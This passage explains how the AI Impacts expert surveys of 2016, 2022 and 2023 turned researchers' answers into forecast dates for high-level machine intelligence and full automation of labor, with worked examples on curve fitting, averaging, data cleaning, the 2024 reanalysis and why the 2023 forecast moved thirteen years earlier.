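- carry out a new study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference
- install the electrical wiring in a new house
- solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics

All seven new tasks have to be done without further human input, and most are projects that would take a person days or longer. They are closer to paid work than the 2016 list, which leaned towards games, perception and short pieces of writing. Earlier editions didn't include them, so their forecasts can't show whether opinion has changed.

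Grace and colleagues also added several questions, which they first tested in interviews with AI researchers and students. Some respondents judged how likely AI systems in 2043 were to have each of 11 traits, such as taking actions to gain power. Others said whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, or what speed of progress would make them most optimistic.

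Two of the older safety questions got new versions. A third wording of the extinction question added the phrase "within the next 100 years", since the other two set no time limit. For the question about the priority of safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example about finding and reducing bias in AI models. This example could have raised support for safety research, because someone might care about biased hiring software without worrying about extinction, but it made no detectable difference (p = 0.56).

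AI Impacts also says it changed the order and flow of the questions somewhat in 2023. Most of the wording stayed the same, but the FAOL block suggests that earlier questions can influence later answers, so the conditions differed slightly from those in 2022.

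## How are the answers combined into one forecast?

Grace and colleagues used essentially the same method in all three editions to turn hundreds of answers into one date. They removed or corrected faulty answers, fitted a curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves.

### From three points to a curve

A respondent in the 2023 survey might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50, which were the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions. Her answers don't include a probability for HLMI within 30 years, so the analysts have to estimate the probabilities between her three points.

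Half of the respondents named years and the other half named probabilities, so reporting the raw answers isn't enough. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the two halves can be averaged together only as complete curves. Complete curves also help compare editions, because "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one survey and 2033 in the next.

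Grace and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. The probability density of a wait of *t* years is

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k* − 1) e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*), for *t* > 0.

Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. *F*(*t*), the chance that the event has happened by year *t*, is the area under this density from 0 to *t*. The scale *θ* stretches or shrinks the curve in time, and the shape *k* controls how tightly the probability bunches around the middle. For the respondent above, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 years give probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at her three dates, very close to her answers.

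A gamma curve suits a waiting time in several ways. It starts at zero today, never falls, and has a long tail for events that may take centuries. Its two parameters can represent separately how long someone expects to wait and how sure she is. If *k* is a whole number, the curve also describes the wait for *k* breakthroughs in a row, each arriving at random at the same average rate. Grace and colleagues don't use this to justify the gamma, though it is a tempting picture of AI research. Adamczewski notes that they never justified the choice, and he knows of no strong argument for it.

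A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. The analysts therefore choose the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski found that when a person's answers don't suit a gamma, this method tends to match two points and miss the third badly, and the missed point is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 90% probability (odds of 9 to 1) for a date 150 years away, but the fitted curve gives odds of about 7,000 to 1. He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

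The gamma distribution also can't represent a belief that the event may never happen. Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, even when it is fitted to the answers of a respondent who thinks there is a one in four chance that HLMI is impossible.

### Averaging the curves

With a curve for each of *n* respondents, the aggregate forecast at any date is the ordinary average of their probabilities:

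*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

Statisticians call this a mixture. It is the forecast you would get by picking a respondent at random and then adopting her beliefs.

The consequences are easiest to see with the simplest gamma curve, the exponential, which has *k* = 1. If a respondent's 50% point is *m* years away, her curve is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

The chance that she is still waiting halves every *m* years. Suppose there are three respondents, whose 50% points are 10, 20 and 200 years away.

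| Years from now | First respondent (10) | Second respondent (20) | Third respondent (200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 25.5 | 83% | 59% | 8% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 16% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 97% | 29% | 75% |

The average reaches 50% where

2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/20) + 2^(−*t*/200) = 1.5,

which is at about 25.5 years. The median of the three individual waits is 20 years and their mean is about 77, so the aggregate is much closer to the median here, but it is not the same thing. None of the three people named 25.5 years.

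If the third respondent moves her 50% point from 200 years to 50 and the other two change nothing, the aggregate falls from about 25.5 years to 20.2, even though the middle respondent's 50% point is still 20 years. This happens because the third respondent now gives a 30% chance of the event happening within 25.5 years, up from 8%. Her change raises the average probability at that date from 50% to 57%, so the average now reaches 50% earlier.

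A change in the 50% year could come from sceptics becoming less sceptical or from everyone shifting slightly, so it does not show that the typical researcher has changed her mind. Telling these explanations apart requires the individual answers, which matter for understanding why the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

Averaging probabilities has a big advantage over averaging years because no single person can push the date back without limit. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities answers, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. A few enormous numbers account for nearly all of both means. When the analysts average probabilities instead, even an extreme sceptic's answer can't be lower than zero.

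### Cleaning the answers

Some answers are inconsistent. The questions are about whether an event will have happened by a given date, so the probability can't fall as the dates get later. Someone who writes 40% for 10 years, 35% for 20 and 25% for 40 has probably misread the question and divided 100% among three periods. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers with falling probabilities, from 206 people.

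They also removed 117 answers in which the probabilities added up to 100%, if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who misreads the question might write 20%, 30% and 50%, which rise as they should. If she meant these as shares of 100%, she should have written 20%, 50% and 100%. Her answer was removed only if she also gave falling probabilities for another milestone, so a few misreadings probably remain in the data. They would make the aggregate forecast slightly too late.

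| Reason for removing an answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fell over time | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities added up to 100%, from someone with falling probabilities elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No numerical probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numerical year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| Answers before cleaning | 5,218 | 17,793 |

Altogether, this comes to roughly 4% of the answers in 2022 and 8% in 2023, counting all the milestones and not just HLMI. The increase is mostly due to incomplete answers and falling probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't explain it, and their account of the cleaning gives the number of people with falling probabilities in 2023 as 206 in one place and 196 in another. The difference is too small to affect the forecast.

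Other answers needed only a correction. Some people who were asked for a number of years wrote a calendar year instead. The analysts treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted the year of the survey, so "2033" became 10 years in the 2023 data. This rule would also change a wait of 2,500 years to 477, but few people are likely to have meant that, and both numbers are far beyond the aggregate date for HLMI. The analysts also changed entries such as "<20" to 20.

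Some people answered "never" or "infinity". Grace and colleagues kept these answers, because removing them would have excluded the most sceptical people and made the forecast too early. The fitting method requires a number, so in 2022 they replaced these answers with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they used 100,000,000 years. The 2023 rule explains the mean of 457,000 years above, because four answers of "never" among the 875 people in that group would be enough to produce it.

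This difference between the two editions should have almost no effect on the HLMI date. In the example with three respondents, replacing the third person's 200 years with 10,000 years moves the aggregate from 25.5 to 28.9 years, and replacing it with "never" moves it to 29.0. Someone whose date is very far away already gives HLMI practically zero probability in the next few decades, so making the date even later can't lower that probability much further. Grace and colleagues likewise report that the number they chose had little effect on their 2023 analysis.

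The third respondent's answer matters more in the upper part of the curve. If she says 200 years, the average reaches 80% after about 150 years. If she says "never", the average can't rise above 67%, so there is no 80% year. Extreme scepticism doesn't change a 50% year much, but an 80% or 90% year can depend almost entirely on the sceptics.

### What the confidence band measures

The published charts show the aggregate curve inside a narrow shaded band labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey has estimated the experts' average opinion. It is not the range that contains 95% of their opinions, so its narrowness does not mean that the experts nearly agree.

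To make the band for the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues drew a new sample of respondents at random from the real one, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the aggregate curve. They did this 10,000 times. At each date, the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities. This technique, called bootstrapping, estimates how much the average would vary if the team repeated the survey with different people from the same population.

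A bigger sample makes the band narrower even if people disagree as much as before. Suppose the probabilities people give for some date have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a very wide spread. With the 461 HLMI answers of 2022, the 95% margin on the average would be about 3 points either way. With the 1,714 answers of 2023, it would be under 2 points. The band in the 2023 chart is thinner than the one for 2022, and Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that this is because the sample was larger, not because opinions converged.

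The raw answers show how much the researchers disagree. In the 2023 fixed-years framing, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, but the middle 70% of respondents gave answers ranging from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski drew the band that actually contains 95% of the individual curves, and it covers nearly the whole chart.

The confidence band also leaves out every source of error except random sampling. If enthusiasts were more likely to answer the survey, or if one of the two framings gives worse forecasts than the other, all 10,000 resamples have the same problem. A narrow band is good evidence that the team has measured the average view of people like its respondents, but it provides very little evidence about whether the forecast is right.

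### The 2024 reanalysis

The method involves several choices that another analyst could reasonably have made differently. Adamczewski tested them on the 2023 data in his December 2024 report for AI Impacts. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had helped run the survey, announced the report in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

Adamczewski tried replacing the gamma with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. He also tried other standard curves and a measure of fit that penalizes large errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. None of these changes made much difference to the aggregate. This somewhat surprised him, given how bad some of the individual fits are, and he suggests that the acceptable majority may outweigh them. The small effect is reassuring about the published dates, because the gamma was the least justified part of the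 method.

Adamczewski's second change was to take the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date instead of the mean. In the example with three respondents, the median curve is the second person's curve, so the 50% year would be 20 years away and would stay there when the third person's answer changed from 200 years to 50. In the real data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, which makes the forecast look more certain. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities at each date or of the dates at each probability.

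I think the mean is worth keeping when opinion is split into camps, as it is for the full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. If 45% of people were sure that FAOL would have arrived by some date and 55% were sure that it would not, the median would be near 0%, while the mean would be 45%. If 10% of people then moved from the second group to the first, the median would jump to nearly 100%.

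Adamczewski also considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme predictions. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the combined result 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%, so he could not use this method without first capping the extreme answers at an arbitrary level.

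His biggest change was to combine HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, weighting them equally. He regards them as two framings of the same question and thinks that people who get two dates will choose the one they like. He looked at 20 papers that cite the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for either event, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, while the other gave both.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
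|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined date of 2073 is 26 years later than the HLMI forecast because it mixes answers from two groups of people who were asked different questions. Adamczewski reports that when he kept the two questions apart, his method gave 50% years very similar to the published ones. His table lists 2110 for FAOL under the original method, but Grace and colleagues published 2116, and he doesn't explain the difference.

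Combining the questions stops people from quoting the earlier date alone, but it also hides the puzzling gap between the two forecasts. AI Impacts does not seem to have adopted the idea. According to Portfolio, the fourth edition still gives separate dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

The new code may be more useful than the new date. The original analysis used notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski replaced them with a tested program and published it with the data. The formula for his flexible curves is proprietary, but he included the fitted curves, so anyone can rerun the analysis with a different averaging method and see how much the dates change.

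## When did researchers expect high-level machine intelligence in 2016, 2022 and 2023?

In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The dates for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) were much later, at 2138 in 2016, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

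The table uses the dates and counts that Grace and colleagues published in 2025. Each waiting time in brackets is the date minus the survey year.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% year | 2061 (45 years) | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) |
| HLMI, 10% year | 2025 (9 years) | 2029 (7 years) | 2027 (4 years) |
| HLMI, number of answers | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| FAOL, 50% year | 2138 (122 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) |
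| FAOL, 10% year | 2036 (20 years) | 2050 (28 years) | 2037 (14 years) |
| FAOL, number of answers | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The counts for 2022 and 2023 include only valid answers, while those for 2016 also include answers that the team later removed. The 2016 counts add up to 356, four more than the number of people who took that survey, although each person should have received only one of the two questions. Grace and colleagues don't explain the extra four, but they are too few to matter. A bigger concern is that the 2016 FAOL question got only 97 answers, split between two framings, so the forecast for each framing is based on about 50 people.

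### Why some published dates differ

Other publications give slightly different dates for the same surveys. In its August 2022 report, AI Impacts gave the wait for HLMI as 36.6 years, which it rounded to 37, and the date as 2059. By January 2024 the date had changed to 2060. Grace and colleagues attribute the change to small code changes and better data cleaning. The 2025 article still gives the 2022 wait as 37 years in one place, although 2060 is 38 years after 2022. If 2059 is used, the drop in 2023 is 12 years instead of 13.

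The 2025 article gives the 2016 forecast for FAOL as 2136 in its text and 2138 in its table. The figures probably differ because Grace and colleagues reported a wait of 122 years in the body of their 2018 article but rounded it to 120 in the abstract. If so, 2138 is more accurate.

A third date for HLMI from the 2016 survey, 2057, is based on the median answer from people who got the fixed-probabilities framing, without any curve-fitting or averaging. AI Impacts used it for comparison with older surveys, most of which had asked the question that way and had medians between 2035 and 2050. The median answer was 40 years, which would make the date 2056, so AI Impacts presumably counted from 2017, when it first wrote up the comparison.

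### From 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of HLMI hardly moved, so the wait fell by seven years, from 45 years to 38. If researchers had still expected HLMI to be 45 years away, the date in 2022 would have been 2067. When Grace announced the first results in August 2022, she wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter in six years. This was correct on the figures she had then, but it is easy to mistake for a large change of opinion, because six of the eight years were just the passing of time.

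The 10% year moved later, from 2025 to 2029. This looks like growing doubt that HLMI could come soon, but the date would have moved later even if nobody had changed their mind. In 2016, respondents had given some probability to HLMI arriving before 2022, and by 2022 they could rule that out. If *F*(*t*) is the 2016 forecast for year *t*, someone who still held that view in 2022 would put the chance of HLMI by year *t* at

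(*F*(*t*) − *F*(2022)) / (1 − *F*(2022)).

The 2016 forecast starts at 0% in 2016 and reaches 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2061. Drawing straight lines between these points makes *F*(2022) about 7%. The formula then moves the 10% year to about 2030 and the 50% year to about 2064. The actual 2022 forecast reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. Unchanged beliefs would therefore explain the later 10% year, but the 50% year came about four years earlier than they would imply.

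The four-year difference between the two surveys' forecasts is within the margin of error, so opinion about HLMI may not have changed at all. If the probabilities that people gave have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the average of 259 answers is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and the 2016 curve takes about four years to rise that much.

For FAOL, the wait until the 50% year grew from 122 years in the 2016 survey to 142 in the 2022 survey. If beliefs had not changed, the 10% year would have been about 2043 and the 50% year about 2142, but the 2022 survey gave later dates for both. Researchers could have become more sceptical about automating every job, but the samples were small. By the same rough method, the margin of error on the 50% year is at least 18 years either way for 2016 and 14 for 2022, so chance could explain most or all of the 26-year difference.

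Hardly anyone could have noticed this rise at the time, because the 2022 report had no combined forecast for FAOL. The 2164 date seems to have first appeared in January 2024, in the preprint that also reported the drop to 2116.

The expected dates for most of the narrow tasks moved later as well. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks from 2016 with the later editions, and 15 had moved to later dates and 3 to earlier ones. They don't say why they used only 18 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, but the timeline chart in the 2018 article also shows 18, so they probably compared those.

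As with the 10% year, a later date for a task does not necessarily mean that researchers expected slower progress. The 2016 forecast dates for three tasks in that chart, including beating the best players at Angry Birds, had passed before the 2022 survey opened, so even respondents who thought AI could already do these tasks had to give later dates. Among the four occupations, the forecasts for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson also moved later, while the forecast for AI researcher moved earlier. There is little sign that researchers came to expect faster AI progress between 2016 and 2022.

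### The drop in 2023

AI Impacts opened the 2023 survey 14 months after it closed the previous one. Between the two surveys, the year by which researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 50% moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent year for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues found both shifts too large to be plausibly due to chance. The expected wait for HLMI fell by 12 years in each framing of the question, from 29 to 17 years in one and from 46 to 34 in the other.

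Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for FAOL fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93. The proportions are similar, even though the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, because the wait for FAOL was much longer to begin with. Different groups of respondents answered the two questions.

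The drop for FAOL also looks smaller over the whole series. The date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but 26 of those years only reversed the rise since 2016, so the 2023 date is 22 years earlier than the 2016 one. The HLMI date did not rise between 2016 and 2022, and almost all of its 14-year drop since 2016 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The forecast years for a 10% chance moved less, by 2 years for HLMI and 13 for FAOL, and both were still slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. For HLMI, the wait for a 10% chance had fallen from nine years to four, so describing the change from 2025 to 2027 as researchers pushing back the earliest plausible date would be accurate but misleading. HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2025, an outcome the 2016 forecast had given a 90% chance.

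The HLMI curve also became steeper. The gap between the year given a 10% chance of HLMI and the year given a 50% chance was 36 years in the 2016 survey, 31 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. For someone planning ahead, this change may matter more than the 50% year alone, because it puts much more of the probability in the late 2020s, the 2030s and the early 2040s.

### How much the individual answers differ

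The 50% year of 2047 combines widely differing answers from 1,714 people. Grace wrote that in the 2022 curves, some respondent basically endorsed nearly any combination of a date and a probability. The larger 2023 sample did not change this, and AI Impacts noted when it announced those results that individuals "disagreed a lot".

In 2016, forecasts differed widely by where respondents had been undergraduates. Grace and colleagues found that the two largest regional groups were Asia, whose respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years (by 2046), and North America, whose respondents gave the same chance within 74 years (by 2090), so the overall date of 2061 was not typical of either group. The two countries with the most respondents differed even more, with 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

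These groups are small, with 68 people from Asia and 64 from North America, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But respondents from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those from North America in all three editions. Nobody has explained why. The researchers read much the same papers and attend the same conferences, so different knowledge of the technology probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

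Disagreement also makes the 10% year easy to misread, because the aggregate can reach 10% even when most researchers give HLMI little or no chance by that year. For example, if one respondent in five gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2027 and everyone else gave it no chance, the aggregate would reach 10% in 2027. The real answers are less extreme, but respondents who expect HLMI early strongly influence the lower part of the curve.

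AI Impacts concluded from the 2016 survey that researchers don't seem to be aware of how much their predictions vary. The survey asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and more than half chose "not much". In 2023, 44% of the 671 people who answered this question chose "not much", 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 10% chose "a lot".

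AI Impacts' conclusion is plausible, but the question is too vague to prove it. People whose forecasts are near the middle of the range can correctly say they don't disagree much with the typical researcher, even if everyone else's forecasts vary widely. It is also unclear how many years "not much" covers. Someone who predicts 2040 may feel she basically agrees with a colleague who predicts 2060, because both expect HLMI this century.

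A commenter on AI Impacts' post about the 2023 results recommended quoting intervals instead of medians. This is good advice, because a range of years is harder to mistake for a consensus than a single year such as 2047. A chart in Grace and colleagues' 2025 article provides such intervals, showing for each milestone the years between which the forecast probability rises from 25% to 75%.

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

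The same reader advised against quoting either HLMI or FAOL alone, because the forecast dates are so far apart. The date for FAOL was 77 years later than the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023.

The order should be the other way round, with FAOL before HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, including coordinating the work and dealing with surprises. AI Impacts describes this order as logically required.

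The contradiction also appears in the forecasts for individual jobs. In the 2023 results, surgeon and AI researcher both reach a 50% chance later than HLMI does. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that machines will outperform people at every task, including every task in AI research, some years before they can do the job of an AI researcher.

In 2016 the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was especially large for the near future. Among respondents given the fixed-years framing, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, while the median for FAOL was 0.01%.

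Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because the software assigned the questions at random. The gap also appeared in more than one region. In 2016 it was about 74 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and about 95 years among those who had studied in North America.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations in their preprint:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and other disasters.
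- The FAOL group had just thought about specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder.
- People may think of physical work when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks.
- People may have given a date for when employers would actually replace workers, even though the question was about feasibility.

They based the last two on their experience testing the questions, and they have no survey data to confirm any of the four.

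The late date for AI researchers helps in judging these ideas. AI research is mostly done at a computer, so physical work can't be the main reason its date is later than the one for HLMI. Slow adoption isn't very convincing either, since AI companies would presumably be among the first to use a machine that did better research for less money. Disruption could delay the automation of any job, but it would have to be very likely and long-lasting to add several decades.

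The most promising remaining explanation seems to be the effect of thinking about specific jobs. People may imagine a machine that is generally very clever when asked about "every task", but when asked about AI researchers, they think of colleagues and everything those colleagues do in a week, much of which no machine can do yet. Naming one of the last jobs to be automated may have made the FAOL date even later. Unless respondents read ahead, though, that can't explain the date for AI researchers, because they gave it before they named the last job.

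In their 2025 article, Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap". The surveys can't show the cause because AI Impacts always asked the occupation questions together and in the same order. A simple experiment would help, in which one random group got the FAOL question on its own, with the instruction about disruption, and another got the HLMI question after the four occupations. If the gap mostly disappeared, the earlier questions and the missing instruction would explain it. If it remained, the cause would more likely be how people understand the words "task" and "occupation".

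Other evidence gives a little support to the earlier HLMI date over the later FAOL date. Grace and colleagues used respondents' estimates of past progress in their own areas to project when each area would reach human level. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years forecast for FAOL. The projection assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, so 19 years is more likely too long than too short. The HLMI date also falls within the range of other forecasts based on judgement rather than a formal model. Grace and colleagues list four such forecasts, made by the time of the 2023 survey, with dates from 2039 to 2060.

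This support is weak. Most of the other forecasters were considering general or transformative AI, which is closer to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to full automation of labor (FAOL), so some agreement with the HLMI forecasts is to be expected. The projections cover only areas that AI researchers work in, but FAOL depends on whichever job is hardest to automate, and there may be no area of AI research devoted to that job.

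## Why did the forecast move thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023?

The forecast most likely moved because many AI researchers changed their minds. The shift is too large to be chance, and the longer list of venues in 2023 made almost no difference to the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Changes in payment or in who chose to respond could have contributed, but their effects would have to be implausibly large to explain most of the shift. It is harder to say why researchers changed their minds, because the survey had no question about that.

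### Chance

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether the shift could be due to chance. The test compares the averages of two groups after dropping the most extreme answers from each. Suppose nine people expect a 50% chance of HLMI in 5, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100 years, and a tenth says "never", which the team recorded as 100,000,000 years in 2023. The ordinary average is about ten million years. Without the two lowest and two highest answers, the average is about 29 years, which describes the group much better.

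The test divides the difference between the two trimmed averages by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one pair of samples to another:

*T* = (*M*₂₀₂₂ − *M*₂₀₂₃) / √(*s*₂₀₂₂² + *s*₂₀₂₃²).

Here *M* is the trimmed average wait in each edition and *s* is the standard error of that average. For HLMI the difference is 12.5 years and *T* is 4.96, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 years. A difference five times its standard error would almost never arise by chance. The 95% interval for the difference is 7.6 to 17.4 years.

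For full automation of labor (FAOL), the predicted wait fell by 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62 years. This drop is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but its true size is very uncertain.

These figures are differences in waiting time, so some of the fall comes from the passing of time. The midpoints of the two surveys are about 15 months apart, so respondents who stuck to the same calendar date would have given a wait about 15 months shorter. For HLMI, respondents' opinions therefore moved by roughly 11 years. Even the lower end of the interval, 7.6 years, is far more than 15 months.

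Grace and colleagues ran the test only on answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, which is about half of the data. A rough calculation can use all of it. The chance of HLMI by 2047 was between 33% and 37% on the 2022 curve, depending on the curve's shape between its published points, and 50% on the 2023 curve. The two averages therefore differ by at least 13 percentage points. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error on that difference is under 4 points.

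### A different group of researchers

If authors at the four venues added in 2023 had expected HLMI much sooner than the other respondents did, the forecast would have moved earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

Differences between venues do not explain the thirteen-year shift. Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents by venue and compared the years in which each group's forecast reached 50%. The difference was 0.25 years for HLMI, 6.3 years for FAOL, and under 0.6 years for every other milestone except Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

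The article doesn't say which group gave earlier forecasts, but the gap between them is too small to explain much of the change either way. People who had published only at the new venues made up 42% of those who opened the 2023 survey, so a gap of 6.3 years between the groups would move the combined FAOL forecast by two or three years, while the actual change was 48 years. For HLMI, the same calculation gives a shift of about a tenth of a year.

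The mix of people could also have changed within the two original conferences, which gain many new authors every year. The region where respondents studied is the characteristic most strongly linked to their HLMI forecasts. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If their share had risen by ten percentage points since 2022, the forecast would have moved by about one year. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would have moved it by about 11 years, less than the 13-year shift.

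A change in respondents' seniority is also an unlikely explanation. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on the 2023 HLMI forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared quarters of the sample with only 36 to 65 people in each, so they could have detected only large differences. But a moderate difference between junior and senior people would matter only if the share of junior people changed enormously in a year.

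### Payment, drop-outs and cleaning

Respondents got $50 in 2023, while the payment in 2022 is unclear. Money may attract people who have no strong feelings about the future of AI, and they may expect HLMI earlier or later than enthusiasts do. Comparing the forecasts of the paid and unpaid groups in the 2023 pilot would show whether payment changes the average opinion, but Grace and colleagues report no such comparison. At a 15% response rate, each group would also have contained only about 90 people who were asked the HLMI question, too few to detect a difference of less than about 10 percentage points.

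Drop-outs can't explain much of the shift in either forecast, even though only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. The questions about HLMI and FAOL came at the start of the 2022 survey, before most of the people who gave up had left. The share of respondents who gave a usable answer to at least one of these questions was 90% in both years (663 of 738 in 2022 and 2,488 of 2,778 in 2023). Drop-outs could have affected the forecasts for narrow tasks, which came later in the questionnaire.

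Differences in data cleaning also explain little of the shift. The team removed about 8% of the answers about milestones in 2023 and 4% in 2022. If the extra 4% had all given HLMI no chance by 2047, putting them back would lower the average probability from 50% to 48%, still far above the 2022 figure. The removal rate for HLMI alone may have been different, but it would have to be several times higher to matter. The two editions also handled answers of "never" differently, but this doesn't affect a trimmed average as long as few people gave that answer.

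Grace and colleagues preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, meaning they filed a plan in advance. This makes it less likely that they chose a method because it gave a dramatic result.

A change in participation bias is harder to rule out. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, surveys like this one may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. If that bias was the same in both years, it would make both dates too early but leave the gap between them roughly the same. It could explain the shift only if it grew between the two surveys.

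Response bias would have to have grown a lot to explain the whole shift. In the most extreme case, every researcher is either certain that HLMI will arrive by 2047 or certain that it won't, and the true split never changed. For the average probability to rise from 35% to 50%, the believers' willingness to answer, relative to the doubters', would have to be 1.9 times as high in 2023 as in 2022. Real opinions are much less extreme, so the factor would have to be even larger, and nothing else in the data suggests a change on this scale. A smaller change is easy to imagine, because a year of headlines about AI may have made people excited by the subject keener to take the survey. If their relative willingness rose by a factor of 1.2, the average would go from 35% to about 39%, which is roughly a quarter of the shift.

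### Which forecasts moved

If researchers did change their minds, the other milestones may show what they changed their minds about. Grace and colleagues ran Yuen's test on all 39 forecasts that appeared in both editions. The table gives some of the results, again for the fixed-probabilities framing only. A positive number means the predicted wait became shorter.

| Milestone | Fall in trimmed average wait (years) | 95% interval |
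|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Publishable mathematical theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Best-selling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Last occupation, as named by the respondent | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
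| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

Forecasts for the narrow tasks moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. Across the 32 tasks in both editions, the 50% year moved 1.0 year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years for this average, but their standard deviation of 2.0 years implies about 0.35. The average shift is clearly above zero with either standard error.

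The evidence that forecasts for individual tasks moved earlier is weak. A test for any change in the wait found a significant drop for seven of the 32 tasks, but the wait would have dropped by 15 months between the surveys even if the forecast date had stayed the same. For six of the seven, the interval for the change includes a 15-month drop, so the date may not have moved. The exception is writing a novel or story good enough for the best-seller list.

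Twelve of the tasks involve language, speech or code, such as translating, answering questions and writing essays. Their trimmed average waits fell by a mean of 2.7 years. Another ten involve games or robots, such as poker, StarCraft and LEGO, and their waits fell by a mean of 1.0 year. Since 15 months passed between the surveys, researchers brought the dates for language tasks forward by nearly a year and a half and hardly changed the dates for games and robots.

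One would expect this pattern if chatbots had impressed the respondents. That explanation also fits the result for truck drivers, since a program's ability to write good essays is little evidence that AI can drive. But this grouping is an interpretation made after the results were published, and some tasks don't fit it. For example, the forecast wait for a two-legged robot that can win a five-kilometre race fell by 3.5 years, more than for most of the language tasks.

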